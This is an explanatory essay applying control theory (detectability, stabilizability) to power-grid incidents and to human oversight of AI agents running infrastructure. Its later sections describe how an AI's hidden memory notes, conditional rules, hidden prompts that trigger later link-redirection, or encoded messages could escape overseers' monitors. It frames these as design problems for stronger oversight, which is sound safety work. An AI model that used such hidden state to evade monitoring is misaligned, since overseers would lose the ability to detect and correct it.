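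A steady disturbance doesn't match the pattern either. A constant push of 1 takes $b$ to −1.4 and the reading to −0.8. To stay hidden, the push would have to follow $b$ and grow by a fifth per step, which a draught or a leak is unlikely to do. For accidental disturbances of limited size, ordinary detectability and a Kalman filter are therefore usually adequate, and requiring the strong condition may mean paying for sensors that add little.

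This reasoning fails when the input comes from an agent, meaning anything whose choices depend on what the corrector measures. Yong and colleagues give the example of a car that has to estimate another vehicle's movements at an intersection. The other driver's steering and braking are unknown inputs, and random noise is a poor model of them.

The agent doesn't have to intend to hide anything. Suppose a second controller sets $d$ to keep $a$ at zero, and the corrector doesn't know what values it chooses. The second controller needs no sensor on $b$, because it can calculate $b$ from its own inputs and successive readings of $a$, then choose $d(t) = -0.5\,a(t) - b(t)$. If $b$ starts at 0.01 and the controller acts from step 1, the reading is zero from step 2 onwards, while $b$ reaches 9.7 at step 40. When the corrector itself held the thermometer at zero, its own growing inputs revealed the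 failure, but here it has no record of the inputs.

The match doesn't have to be exact. If $d = -0.99\,b$, then $b$ grows by 19 percent per step and reaches 11.6 at step 40, when the reading is only 0.17.

Eising and Trentelman state an equivalent form of the strong condition that fits this case well. A system is strongly detectable if and only if it stays detectable under every feedback rule $d = Kx$ that something inside it might apply, which means that the pair $(A + GK,\ C + HK)$ passes the ordinary test for every $K$. The two-variable system fails for the rule $d = -b$, which turns it into

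$$A + GK = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1.2\end{bmatrix}$$

with a sensor on the first variable only. Someone who could be sure which rule the agent follows would need to check only that one. When the agent can change its rule, or nobody knows the rule, the corrector needs the condition to hold for all of them, or a limit on the push that the agent cannot lift.

Research on the security of control systems starts from the same worst case, treating the unknown inputs as an attacker's choices. The mathematics is the same whether the inputs come from an attacker, a badly placed controller or an AI system, although whether a given AI system reacts to what its overseers measure is an empirical question. Failing the strong test means only that some sequence of inputs would keep the hidden part concealed, so the next step is to establish whether anything inside the system could produce that sequence.

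## A power grid judged by the test

An electricity grid has far more state variables than anyone measures. In *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) simulated the western North American grid using a model with 29,680 connection points (buses) and 5,577 generators. Engineers damped a continental oscillation on the western grid faster with two measurements and one actuator. In Spain, on 28 April 2025, operators also brought two oscillations under control, but the whole grid collapsed eleven minutes later.

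### Swings between regions

Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and the lines between them act somewhat like springs. If the generators in one region run slightly ahead, more power flows out of the region and slows them down. Whole regions can therefore swing against each other, and each swing takes one to five seconds.

These *inter-area oscillations* are modes, and engineers describe each one by its frequency and its *damping ratio*. At a ratio of 10 percent, each swing is about 0.53 times as large as the one before, and at 2 percent about 0.88 times. At zero the swings stay the same size, and below zero they grow.

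On 10 August 1996, a growing north–south oscillation at 0.25 Hz led to a blackout in western North America. Its damping ratio had been about 8 percent before a line sagged into a tree and tripped. A relay then wrongly disconnected a second line, and the ratio fell to about 2 percent. After further losses, the swing in power between Oregon and California grew from 25 to 1,600 MW in about 70 seconds, a factor of 1.27 per cycle.

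Venkatasubramanian and colleagues repeated the calculation in a model validated against this event. With all three lines between Oregon and California in service, the damping ratio was 4.8 percent. With either of the first two lines out of service it was about 2 percent, and with the third out it was −4.1 percent. Opening that third line changes the factor that multiplies the oscillation's amplitude each cycle from 0.74 to 1.29. A Hautus test result therefore holds only for the set of lines and power flows used to calculate it.

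### Two measurements and one actuator

The Pacific DC Intertie is a direct-current line between the Pacific Northwest and southern California. Power electronics set its flow, so a controller can change the flow within hundredths of a second. *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that uses the line to damp oscillations. Sandia National Laboratories, Montana Technological University and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, developed the controller together.

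The controller measures the grid's frequency at John Day, in northern Oregon, and at Malin, near the California border. It uses phasor measurement units (PMUs), which stamp their readings with GPS time so that measurements from distant places can be compared. It multiplies the difference between the two frequencies by a gain and adds the result to the power scheduled on the line. At a gain of 9 MW per millihertz, a difference of 10 millihertz changes the flow by 90 MW. If an instrument fails, the controller switches to another of twelve possible pairs.

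This grid has five known major inter-area modes. The controller targets the most troublesome one, near 0.4 Hz, which dominates the frequency difference between John Day and Malin and responds strongly to the Intertie. The Intertie has little effect on the modes centred on British Columbia and Montana, or on a slower north–south mode near 0.25 Hz, which engineers can control best through generators in Alberta. The design relies on those modes dying out by themselves, as stabilizability allows.

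To test the controller, engineers switched on a 1,400 MW braking resistor for half a second and recorded the swing that followed with the controller on and off. The table gives the damping ratio of the target mode.

| Year | Gain (MW per millihertz) | Controller off | Controller on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| 2017 | 9 | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| 2018 | 9 | 9.8% | 15.8% |
| 2016 | 12 | 12.7% | 17.8% |
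| 2017 | 12 | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| 2018 | 15 | 10.2% | 16.1% |

The damping ratio rose in every pair of tests. Both the smallest and the largest increase came at the lowest gain, and Schoenwald and colleagues caution that the estimates vary too much to confirm that a higher gain adds more damping. They also tracked the other modes through separate measurements. The Montana mode was nearly identical with and without the controller. The 0.25 Hz mode got slightly worse in some tests and better in another. They concluded that the controller had little or no effect on it.

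Because the target mode was already well damped during the tests, they show that the controller makes an oscillation decay faster, but not that it can stop a growing one. Its correction is limited to 125 MW in either direction, far less than the swings of 1996. For four weeks in 2018, the controller ran with none of the team on site and its correction limited to 25 MW. It responded correctly to several faults and did no harm, but it improved damping only modestly.

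The gain also has an upper limit. Above 14 MW per millihertz, less than doubling the gain would make the loop unstable, and at about 28 it would probably become unstable near 4 Hz. The controller slightly amplifies oscillations between 3 and 5 Hz, but this matters little because oscillations that fast do not spread far. In 2019 the controller was still a prototype that might later be used permanently.

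Engineers had tried the same actuator in the 1970s with a different measurement, the power flow on the parallel alternating-current lines. This damped the target mode better but made another mode unstable. Later analysis showed that the path from the Intertie to that measurement has a zero, which limits the usable gain. Measuring the frequency difference between distant places avoids this problem. In *Sandia Labs Pioneers Tech To Solves Old Problematic Power Grid Phenomenon*, Manos quotes David Schoenwald, who worked on the new controller, as saying that a controller without a wide-area picture would be "somewhat blind".

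The designers could check the rest of the grid instead of assuming it was harmless. They had about 30 years of tests and model studies of its main modes, and nearly 100 probing tests in which engineers varied the flow on the line with the feedback disconnected and recorded the response. Every test indicated that the controller would add damping to any mode between 0.1 and 1 Hz that it could move. This held when Alberta was disconnected from the grid, which tends to weaken the target mode.

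### The blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain and up to 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel's final report of 20 March 2026 describes the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in each cycle without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines supply it. Power plants can absorb it, as can coils called *shunt reactors*, which Spanish operators switch by hand.

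The times and amounts below come from the panel's media briefing (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026) and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the 472-page report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz, driven by power converters in southern Spain |
| 12:19–12:22 | Inter-area oscillation at 0.2 Hz |
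| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units account for another 208 MW. Net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips: 355 MW lost |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz trip: 727 MW lost |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect: 928 MW lost |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
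| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects |

Operators saw both oscillations and responded by reducing exports to France and switching 11 lines into service. According to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, the damping ratio rose from near zero to about 6 percent in the first oscillation and about 4 percent in the second, and both died out. According to the panel's briefing, the measures were successful but raised the voltage, which stayed within the operational range. Lines absorb less reactive power when they carry less power, and each extra line supplies some. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

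Many Spanish renewable plants operated at a fixed *power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical setting, cutting output by 500 MW removes about 100 MVAr of absorption (MVAr is the unit of reactive power). The generation lost at Granada had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage at other plants, whose protection relays then disconnected them too.

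Whether one disconnection causes the next depends on the margin between the present voltage and the voltage at which the next plant disconnects. Suppose that each disconnection raises the voltage at neighbouring plants by 2 kV. A plant with a margin of 3 kV stays connected and the cascade ends, but one with a margin of 1 kV disconnects too and raises the voltage for the rest. Margins were thin in Spain, where the rules allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on occasion but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV.

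### What the operators could see and move

The panel names many interacting causes and does not use the terms detectability and stabilizability. Applying them here is a loose interpretation, because a relay that trips at a threshold has no fixed factor for a rank test to check. The two questions still apply to each part of the grid.

| Part of the grid | Did the operators see it? | Could they move it in time? |
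|---|---|---|
| The two oscillations | Yes | Yes, with exports and lines |
| Voltage on the 400 kV network | Yes | Only slowly, mostly by hand |
| Voltage at the plants' own relays | Often not | No |
| Generators below 1 MW | Largely not | No |

The oscillations pass both parts of the test. But the measures against them also raised the voltage, a kind of spillover we would miss if we judged the correction by damping alone. Like the wall with the cubic term, the grid still damped small disturbances, so nothing looked unstable, but it could tolerate less disturbance before the cascade began.

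Operators could see the network voltage and had the means to lower it. At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest in time. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the rise. The stabilizability check ignores such delays, as well as limits on the input. Some of the automatic equipment also fell short of its planned performance. Several large conventional generators met their reference for reactive power less than 75 percent of the time, so the controller in effect had less influence on the voltage than its model assumed.

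The Granada transformer tripped on overvoltage while the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, below even the stricter European limit of 420 kV. Many relays measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the network's voltage is normal. This resembles the wall that cracks while the thermometer shows nothing unusual. Responsibility was also divided between plant owners, who set the relays, and grid operators, who watched the network. The panel found that some relays were set to trip below the required voltage and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

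The generators below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar, come closest to being a hidden part that everyone treated as harmless. Neither the transmission operators nor the local network operators could monitor or control most of them. Each is too small to matter alone, but the same voltage acts on all of them, so their failures need not average out as independent failures largely would. Data from two inverter manufacturers show that rooftop systems disconnected as the transmission voltage rose. The local grids then drew more power from the transmission network, which reduced the load on some lines and raised the voltage further. The small-gain check applies to this kind of feedback.

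For the operators, the cuts in output at 12:32 were unknown inputs. Market schedules explain some of them, but nobody has fully explained why the smaller units ramped down or disconnected. The rules also did not limit how fast the large plants at fixed power factor could ramp.

The automatic defence acted on the wrong variable. When the frequency fell, it disconnected customers, which helps when generation is short but also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. According to Power Magazine, the panel concluded that the defence plans worked as specified but were not equipped to stop a fast cascade caused by overvoltage.

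The official scale for classifying incidents also has a duration threshold that short peaks don't reach, although a short peak can do the damage, as with the coupled hidden pair. In Spain the voltage was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds, but a voltage violation must last more than 30. The oscillations did not meet any of the criteria either, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reprints this part of the final report.

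More sensors alone would probably not have saved the grid in the last minute. Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of step with Europe, too little time for people to act on better information. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more rotating mass in the generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step. Better information would have been useful earlier, by showing how little margin was left.

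Albustami and Taha designed a method that calculates, for each possible event, the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the next few moments, with bounds on missing data. If the bounds are too wide, the method does not classify the event as safe. In simulations that included a 2,000-bus system built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. The method requires the relay settings or bounds on them, information that Spain's operators did not reliably have.

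### What the operator and the generators dispute

Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said "There is no single cause" (Euronews, 2026). According to the panel's briefing, the report is not to be used to assign liability. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, had a representative on the panel, although experts from two unaffected operators led it. Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the report was published, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

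EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is the fullest technical statement of the generators' side. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid EPRI, a non-profit American research institute, for the review. It uses their data and public reports up to October 2025, and EPRI states that the review does not assign blame.

Most of its observations nevertheless concern the operator's side. Fewer large generators that could control voltage were online than at any time in recent years. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which EPRI thinks can impair their grasp of the situation. EPRI also notes that Spain had had repeated overvoltages and disconnections before that day.

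EPRI also disputes the success of the damping measures. It estimated a damping ratio close to zero during the oscillations and concluded that the measures were relatively ineffective. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also found values near zero during the oscillations, but their estimates rose at about 12:08 and 12:21, when the oscillations died out. The two sets of estimates are compatible, and the later rise is good evidence that each oscillation was brought to an end. EPRI's argument that operators treated the symptoms is stronger, since a second oscillation followed within a quarter of an hour. EPRI would have preferred operators to start generators with tuned stabilizers, such as hydro plants, because switching lines in tends to damp inter-area oscillations less. In simulations by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, the effect of switching lines varied with the lines chosen and the power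 flows.

The panel also attributed part of the problem to the generators, citing relay settings and conventional units that fell short on reactive power. These findings are compatible with EPRI's, because a grid has less control over its voltage both when few voltage-controlling units are online and when some of those units underperform.

### Monitoring, data exchange and safer hidden parts

Several of the panel's recommendations would give operators more measurements. The panel recommends installing more PMUs and using them to detect and locate oscillations as they happen. Too few PMUs were in place to reconstruct the oscillations fully even afterwards, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The panel also recommends that operators be able to see their reactive power reserves in real time, and to see power flows and the status of small generators down to individual local lines.

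The panel recommends a permanent framework for exchanging data among transmission operators, local network operators and generators, so that investigators don't have to negotiate access after each incident. Operators should share dynamic models of the European grid and save a common snapshot of the grid immediately after a major event. They should also check the relay settings of power plants and investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, so that small incidents provide information about hidden margins.

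Other recommendations would make the voltage easier to change or would limit disturbances to it. Shunt reactors should switch automatically, generators should respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, and output should change less abruptly. Spain should keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kV, which would widen the gap between normal operating voltages and those that trigger disconnection.

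For rooftop solar, the panel also recommends new technical requirements that would keep small units connected through short periods of high voltage, which needs no extra sensors. Operators could then leave most of the units unmonitored, because the units would no longer drop out together and push the voltage up. Someone still has to verify that installed units behave as required, and manufacturers and operators are to study how they behave now. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone carries them out.

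## Stating the condition for AI-run infrastructure

On the Spanish grid, the parts that operators couldn't see were mostly relays and solar inverters, which follow fixed settings. When AI systems make the routine decisions in a service, the hidden part also includes the decision-maker. Nobody can write down a matrix $A$ for such a system, so the rank test doesn't apply directly. But we can still ask whether something hidden fades on its own, whether it shows in the readings, and whether someone can change it.

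Together with the checks from earlier sections, these questions lead to four requirements. People could correct AI-run infrastructure from a partial view if all four were true:

1. Anything hidden that doesn't fade by itself and could push the service out of its safe range shows up early enough in a reading that the AI can't alter.
2. People can move each such thing in time, without relying on the AI to carry out the correction.
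3. Everything else that stays hidden fades fast enough, does no damage on the way and feeds back only weakly. The evidence for this comes from something other than the AI's outputs.
4. The AI's own actions stay within limits that the AI can't lift.

The limits matter because the AI's actions are unknown inputs to anyone who doesn't record them. Without limits, the readings would have to pass the strong test, which is impossible when a system has more independent unknown inputs than sensors. For example, a system with ten gauges would fail if an AI set forty valves independently and nobody recorded its commands.

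### Three kinds of hidden state

The service has its own variables, such as water levels, temperatures and wear. Engineers can often calculate these variables' decay rates from physics, and they can usually add a sensor where one is missing.

The AI system's state is text. A language model works from a *context window*, the limited stretch of text it processes at each step, and many AI agents also keep notes or files from one task to the next. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines an agent's state as the full window plus this persistent memory. The *harness*, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, determines which part of that state reaches the model at each step. The window and memory are ordinary data on a computer, so unlike the temperature of the wall without a thermometer, they stay hidden only if nobody records them or their owner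 doesn't share them.

The third kind is the model's trained dispositions, meaning how it tends to respond to situations, including ones that haven't come up yet. Training fixes these in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations. The developer can read every weight exactly, so no sensor is missing, but has no way to calculate from the weights what the model would do in every situation.

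In the linear notation, a disposition is part of the rule by which the system moves, not part of the state $x$. An overseer who doesn't know the AI's dispositions is like someone who doesn't know which feedback rule $d = Kx$ an agent follows, and so needs the test to hold for every $K$. Dispositions don't fade between training runs, and a new version of the model can change them suddenly. A check of one version doesn't carry over to the next, just as a check of a grid's damping ratio doesn't carry over after a line opens.

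### An invented water network

In this invented example, AI agents run the pumps of a water network that moves 100 megalitres (ML) a day and keeps 10 ML in storage. If the agents pump 1 percent too little, storage loses 1 ML a day and is empty in ten days. Storage adds up every past error and nothing brings it back to its target, so its factor is exactly 1 and someone has to monitor it.

Excess chlorine, by contrast, washes out quickly. At 100 ML a day, the water in storage turns over ten times a day. If the storage is well mixed and the agents overdose it once, less than 0.01 percent of the excess is left a day later, even without chemical breakdown. Operators can ignore past mistakes of this kind, but not a mistake that the agents repeat every day, because it keeps the chlorine at the wrong level. Too little chlorine may also let bacteria grow in the pipes, and bacteria don't die out by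 themselves.

Now suppose an agent has stored a note that the intake meter reads 1 percent low, and the note is wrong. The agent then pumps 1 ML a day too little for as long as it has the note. Let $s$ be the deviation of storage from 10 ML, $n$ the daily shortfall that the note causes, and $u$ the extra pumping that human operators order:

$$s(t+1) = s(t) - n(t) + u(t), \qquad n(t+1) = n(t)$$

Both factors are 1. With a gauge on the storage, the sensor check passes, because the operators can work out $n$ from two successive levels and their own orders, without reading the note.

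The control check fails. At $\lambda = 1$,

$$\begin{bmatrix}\lambda I - A & B\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

has rank 1 instead of 2. The operators can offset the note by ordering 1 ML of extra pumping every day, but no amount of pumping removes it. For that they need an input that acts on $n$, which means permission to edit or delete the agent's memory.

A conditional note is worse. Suppose the agent has stored a rule to close the northern main whenever storage falls below 4 ML. While storage is near 10 ML, the rule affects no reading, and it doesn't fade. The operators would first learn of it when storage fell below 4 ML and they had the least room for error.

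### What a language model's output reveals

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether someone who reads only a model's output can work out its state. To their knowledge, this was the first such analysis of language models. By "feelings" they mean inner trajectories that never show in the output, and they explicitly don't claim that the models are sentient. The paper was published as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025).

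A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In their description, the state is a sliding window of the last $c$ tokens, so each new token pushes out the oldest. After $t$ tokens of output, a reader knows the last $t$ entries of the window, and after $c$ tokens the reader knows all of it. The proof is short because the output and the state are the same text. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and an overseer missed the starting text, the overseer has to read 200,000 tokens of output to know the full state.

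The theorem is about recovering the whole window, but it also implies the weaker condition. Without new text, a sliding window empties in $c$ steps, so all its factors are zero. Anything an overseer missed drops out. An instruction can outlast the window only if the model keeps rewriting it in its output, where the overseer can read it.

This inference has limits. Real agents also receive tool results and messages from other agents in their window, so the overseer needs a record of those too. Many agent systems have the model summarize old text and continue from the summary instead of letting the text slide out of the window, and a summary that the overseer can't read works like persistent memory. Liu and colleagues also proved that recovery can fail if a model passes vectors of numbers back to itself instead of words. An overseer who has the complete text can still miss a message that the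 model has encoded in it.

Recovery can also fail when someone else has put text where the reader can't see it. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a service's provider places ahead of the user's text. To model a hidden one, Liu and colleagues added a slot to the state that never leaves the window and doesn't appear in the output. They tried 100 different hidden prompts, each one token long, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. In the worst case, 35 percent of the hidden prompts gave identical output with GPT-2 and 20 percent with LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompt could be a vector that doesn't correspond to any word, the figures were 70 percent for GPT-2 and 15 percent for LLaMA-2-7B.

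A well-chosen question makes hidden prompts easier to tell apart. In a test with 1,000 hidden prompts on GPT-2, an optimized user prompt reduced the largest group with identical output to 1 percent of the prompts, though not to a single prompt. Similarly, inspecting the wall worked only if someone disturbed it first. Both models are old and the hidden prompts were very short, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Different hidden prompts can still produce identical outputs, whatever the percentages are.

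Their last experiment is the closest to the conditional note. They built a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B answer exactly as it would under a harmless prompt up to a chosen point, then direct the user to a web link. Making such a prompt took less than ten minutes on ordinary graphics cards. Two hidden prompts can produce identical outputs for any length of time and still lead to different behaviour afterwards.

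### Memory that stays

Content the overseer missed drops out of the window but can stay in persistent memory. Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of hidden content and found neither observable. One kind stays constant, while the other keeps only half of itself at each step as the model adds new material. The constant kind has a factor of 1, so it can never be detectable while it stays out of the output. In the fading kind, the unseen starting content shrinks to about a millionth in 20 steps, but the added material might still carry the starting content's influence forward, so this kind needs a separate check.

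Applied to the water network, the distinction gives the following picture:

| Hidden thing | Does it fade by itself? | Where it could show | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in stored water | No | Level gauge | Pumps |
| A single wrong chlorine dose | Yes, within a day | Samples at the tap | Later doses |
| Unseen text in the window | Yes, after a full window of new text | Transcript | A restart |
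| An agent's stored notes | No | The memory files, or their effect on pumping | Editing or deletion |
| Trained dispositions | No | Only situations that bring them out | Retraining, or another model |

Later work on observability has mostly been about the internal state of a model. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models* (2025) examines when outputs determine the starting state of models such as Mamba, which keep a running internal state. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes versions of Mamba whose matrices are designed to make the state observable.

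In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) define the state of the whole controlled system to include the agent's memory, the physical plant, the controller's settings and its current goal. In the linear version of their model, they assume that every mode of the memory decays. This excludes the case of a stored note, because a file on a disk doesn't decay. They also list drift as a risk of unbounded memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, treats the repair of stale, poisoned or wrong memory as a central question, along with how memory spreads between sessions, users and agents.

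Failures that spread between agents can raise the factor above 1. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes a composite scenario in which one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a shared store. Other agents act on the entry and lock accounts across the company. The quantity to control is $k$, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, which works like a mode's factor. With $k = 0.8$, one wrong entry leads to an average of five failures, including itself. With $k = 1.1$, the number of new failures grows by about a tenth in each round.

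### Whether correction needs understanding

Whether control theory is a good guide to AI systems is in dispute. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier objects that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which makes its results hard to generalize or compare. The paper proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware up to society, with a statement of what people can measure and change at each layer. It describes the middle layers, which cover training, behaviour and internal representations, as only partially observable.

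Perrier's toy example shows how much and how little the formal test contributes. Training changes a list of $n$ weights $w$, and one score $y$ measures the model's behaviour:

$$w(t+1) = w(t) - u(t) + \text{noise}, \qquad y(t) = c^{\mathsf T} w(t) + \text{noise}$$

Here $A$ is the identity matrix, so every combination of weights has a factor of 1, and the single score shows only one combination. At $\lambda = 1$ the Hautus matrix has rank 1, but detectability requires rank $n$. A developer who saw only the score could keep it on target while every other combination drifted. Perrier's developer regulates the weights directly, which is realistic because developers can read them. But the example also assumes that $c$ is known, and nobody has a general formula connecting a real model's weights to its behaviour, so the formal analysis replaces a measurement problem with a modelling problem that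 is no easier.

Some arguments from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms, imply that people can't correct what they don't understand. W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety* holds that a regulator can keep a variable within bounds only if it has a different response for each disturbance that needs one. Roger Conant and Ashby added that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. Telukunta and colleagues apply both ideas to AI agents. The variety that people can handle, multiplied by the gain from tools such as automatic triage, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. If agents can produce 50,000 kinds of situation and the staff can handle 500, the tools have to multiply the staff's capacity by 100. Without tools, they write, human oversight fails because of this mathematical shortfall, not because of poor management.

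The formal version of the law requires only that the entropy of the oversight system be at least the information that oversight and agent behaviour share. That is true of any two random quantities, so every oversight system meets this requirement. An oversight system can fail the version with the multiplied capacity, but whether it does depends on how someone groups behaviour into kinds.

The grouping also makes a reply possible under the weaker condition. In the water network, the agents may make thousands of different decisions a day, but these affect storage only through the total amount pumped, which one gauge and one pump are enough to handle. Past dosing mistakes need no response because they fade. The overseers have to match only the variety of ways in which the AI can do lasting harm. This is much smaller than the variety of its behaviour if the AI can only set pumps, but it may not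 be if the AI can also sign contracts and message staff.

The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s, makes the claim about models precise. Under this principle, a controller that removes a persistent disturbance completely, and still does so when the system's coefficients shift a little, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Suppose the wrong note causes a loss of 1 ML a day and the operators' rule adds half of any shortfall from 10 ML. Storage then settles at 8 ML, where half the shortfall equals the daily loss. If the rule also adds a tenth of the running total of past shortfalls, storage returns to 10 ML, even if the operators don't know that a note causes the loss. Like the note, the running total has a factor of 1, so it is a model of a constant loss.

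An abstract version of the principle applies to systems that move between separate states. If an overseer's signals eventually distinguish every state of the system, and the overseer's own record is enough to predict the next signal, then the overseer contains a complete copy of the system. This seems to require the overseer of a powerful AI to be as complex as the AI, but the result assumes full observability, meaning signals that eventually distinguish every state. Detectability does not require this, so an overseer can have a much smaller model. Not every smaller model is adequate, though. Suppose a robot walks along a line and the overseer records only whether its position is an even or an odd number. The overseer predicts every reading correctly while the robot walks further and further away.

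The reply to the cyberneticists is therefore limited, because the theorem reduces the need for sensors but not the need to understand the system. The observer in the earlier design needed no sensor on the wall, but it still contained a model of the visible part, and someone had to have grounds for believing that the wall would cool.

In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study controllers that receive only a compressed summary of the sensor data, which a neural network has learned to produce. They prove that, in the linear case, such a controller can stabilize the system if and only if the system is detectable from the summary.

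They also prove that the usual way of training such summaries can lose exactly the modes that detectability requires. The network learns to make its next summary predictable, with a penalty for giving the same summary for everything. In the example system, the combination $5x_1 - 3h$ meets both aims. It changes with the state, and its next value is always 0.9 times the present one plus five times the input, so a model can predict it without error. But it is zero on the growing pattern (21, 30, 35), so a controller that saw only this number would predict it perfectly while the reaction ran away.

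Toso and colleagues address this by also training the network to infer the actions the controller took during a run from the run's first and last summaries. This forces the summary to keep whatever the actions can move. On two small unstable systems, a controller using the revised summary succeeded where one using the ordinary summary failed. The revised summary may still lose growing modes that no action can reach, but no controller could correct those.

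Overseers who rely on an AI system's reports face a similar risk. A daily report on the water network could always be correct about pump efficiency, pressure and chlorine, and be easy to check against the next day's report, yet leave out storage.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system in a safe state.

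These duties don't apply yet. Telukunta and colleagues give August 2026 as the start, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed areas of use, such as water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

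The article is closer to the weaker condition than to full observability. Monitoring for anomalies corresponds to the sensor check, and overriding or stopping the system corresponds to the control check. The article doesn't require overseers to see all of the AI's internal workings, but it does require them to understand what the system can and can't do, which fits the point that a corrector needs a model of the system it corrects.

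But Article 14 has no counterpart to requirement 3. It doesn't require evidence that whatever the overseers can't monitor will fade, or of how fast. If an anomaly never shows, as with the conditional note, an overseer could meet every listed duty and still have nothing to act on.

The duty to stop the system safely is also hard to meet. If the pumps stop when the operators stop the agents, demand of 100 ML a day empties the 10 ML of storage in 2.4 hours. The network has a safe state only if something else takes over the pumps before then.

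In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for human oversight in which intervening requires both the understanding to recognize that something is wrong and the causal influence to change it. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They divide oversight into layers. Operators correct single outputs as they happen, developers retrain or redesign the system over weeks, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

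Because of this division, the party that sees a problem may again not be the one that can correct it. The water company's operators can see storage fall, but perhaps only the software vendor can delete the agents' notes, and only the model's developer can change its dispositions. If they don't communicate in time, the company could run out of water even if each does its job.

### Design choices that could make the condition hold

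The designers of an AI system largely choose which states stay hidden, which fade on their own and which the AI can affect, so they can build a service to meet the condition.

The most basic choice is to use sensors that don't depend on the AI. The level gauge should send its reading straight to the control room, because a reading that passes through the agents becomes their report of the level. The number and placement of the sensors also matter. Suppose two reservoirs hold 5 ML each and the operators can measure only the total. If the agents move 1 ML a day from one to the other, the first is empty in five days while the total stays at 10 ML. A gauge on each reservoir would show the transfer on the first day.

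Stored notes don't decay on their own, so regular memory resets have to take the place of decay. Suppose the company must always keep 4 ML for firefighting. A note that lowers storage by 1 ML a day uses up the other 6 ML in six days, so a reset must come before then, and the operators must refill storage between resets. A reset doesn't help if the agents then draw the same wrong conclusion from the same evidence. If the agents share memory, a reset has to clear every copy at once, or one agent's notes restore the rest. Telukunta and colleagues recommend an expiry time on shared entries, a record of who wrote each one, and limits on who may write.

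Resets also delete notes that are true and useful. If the meter does read 1 percent low, the agents will lose that fact every few days. The company can keep such facts in a register that people read and approve, which moves them from the hidden part to the measured part.

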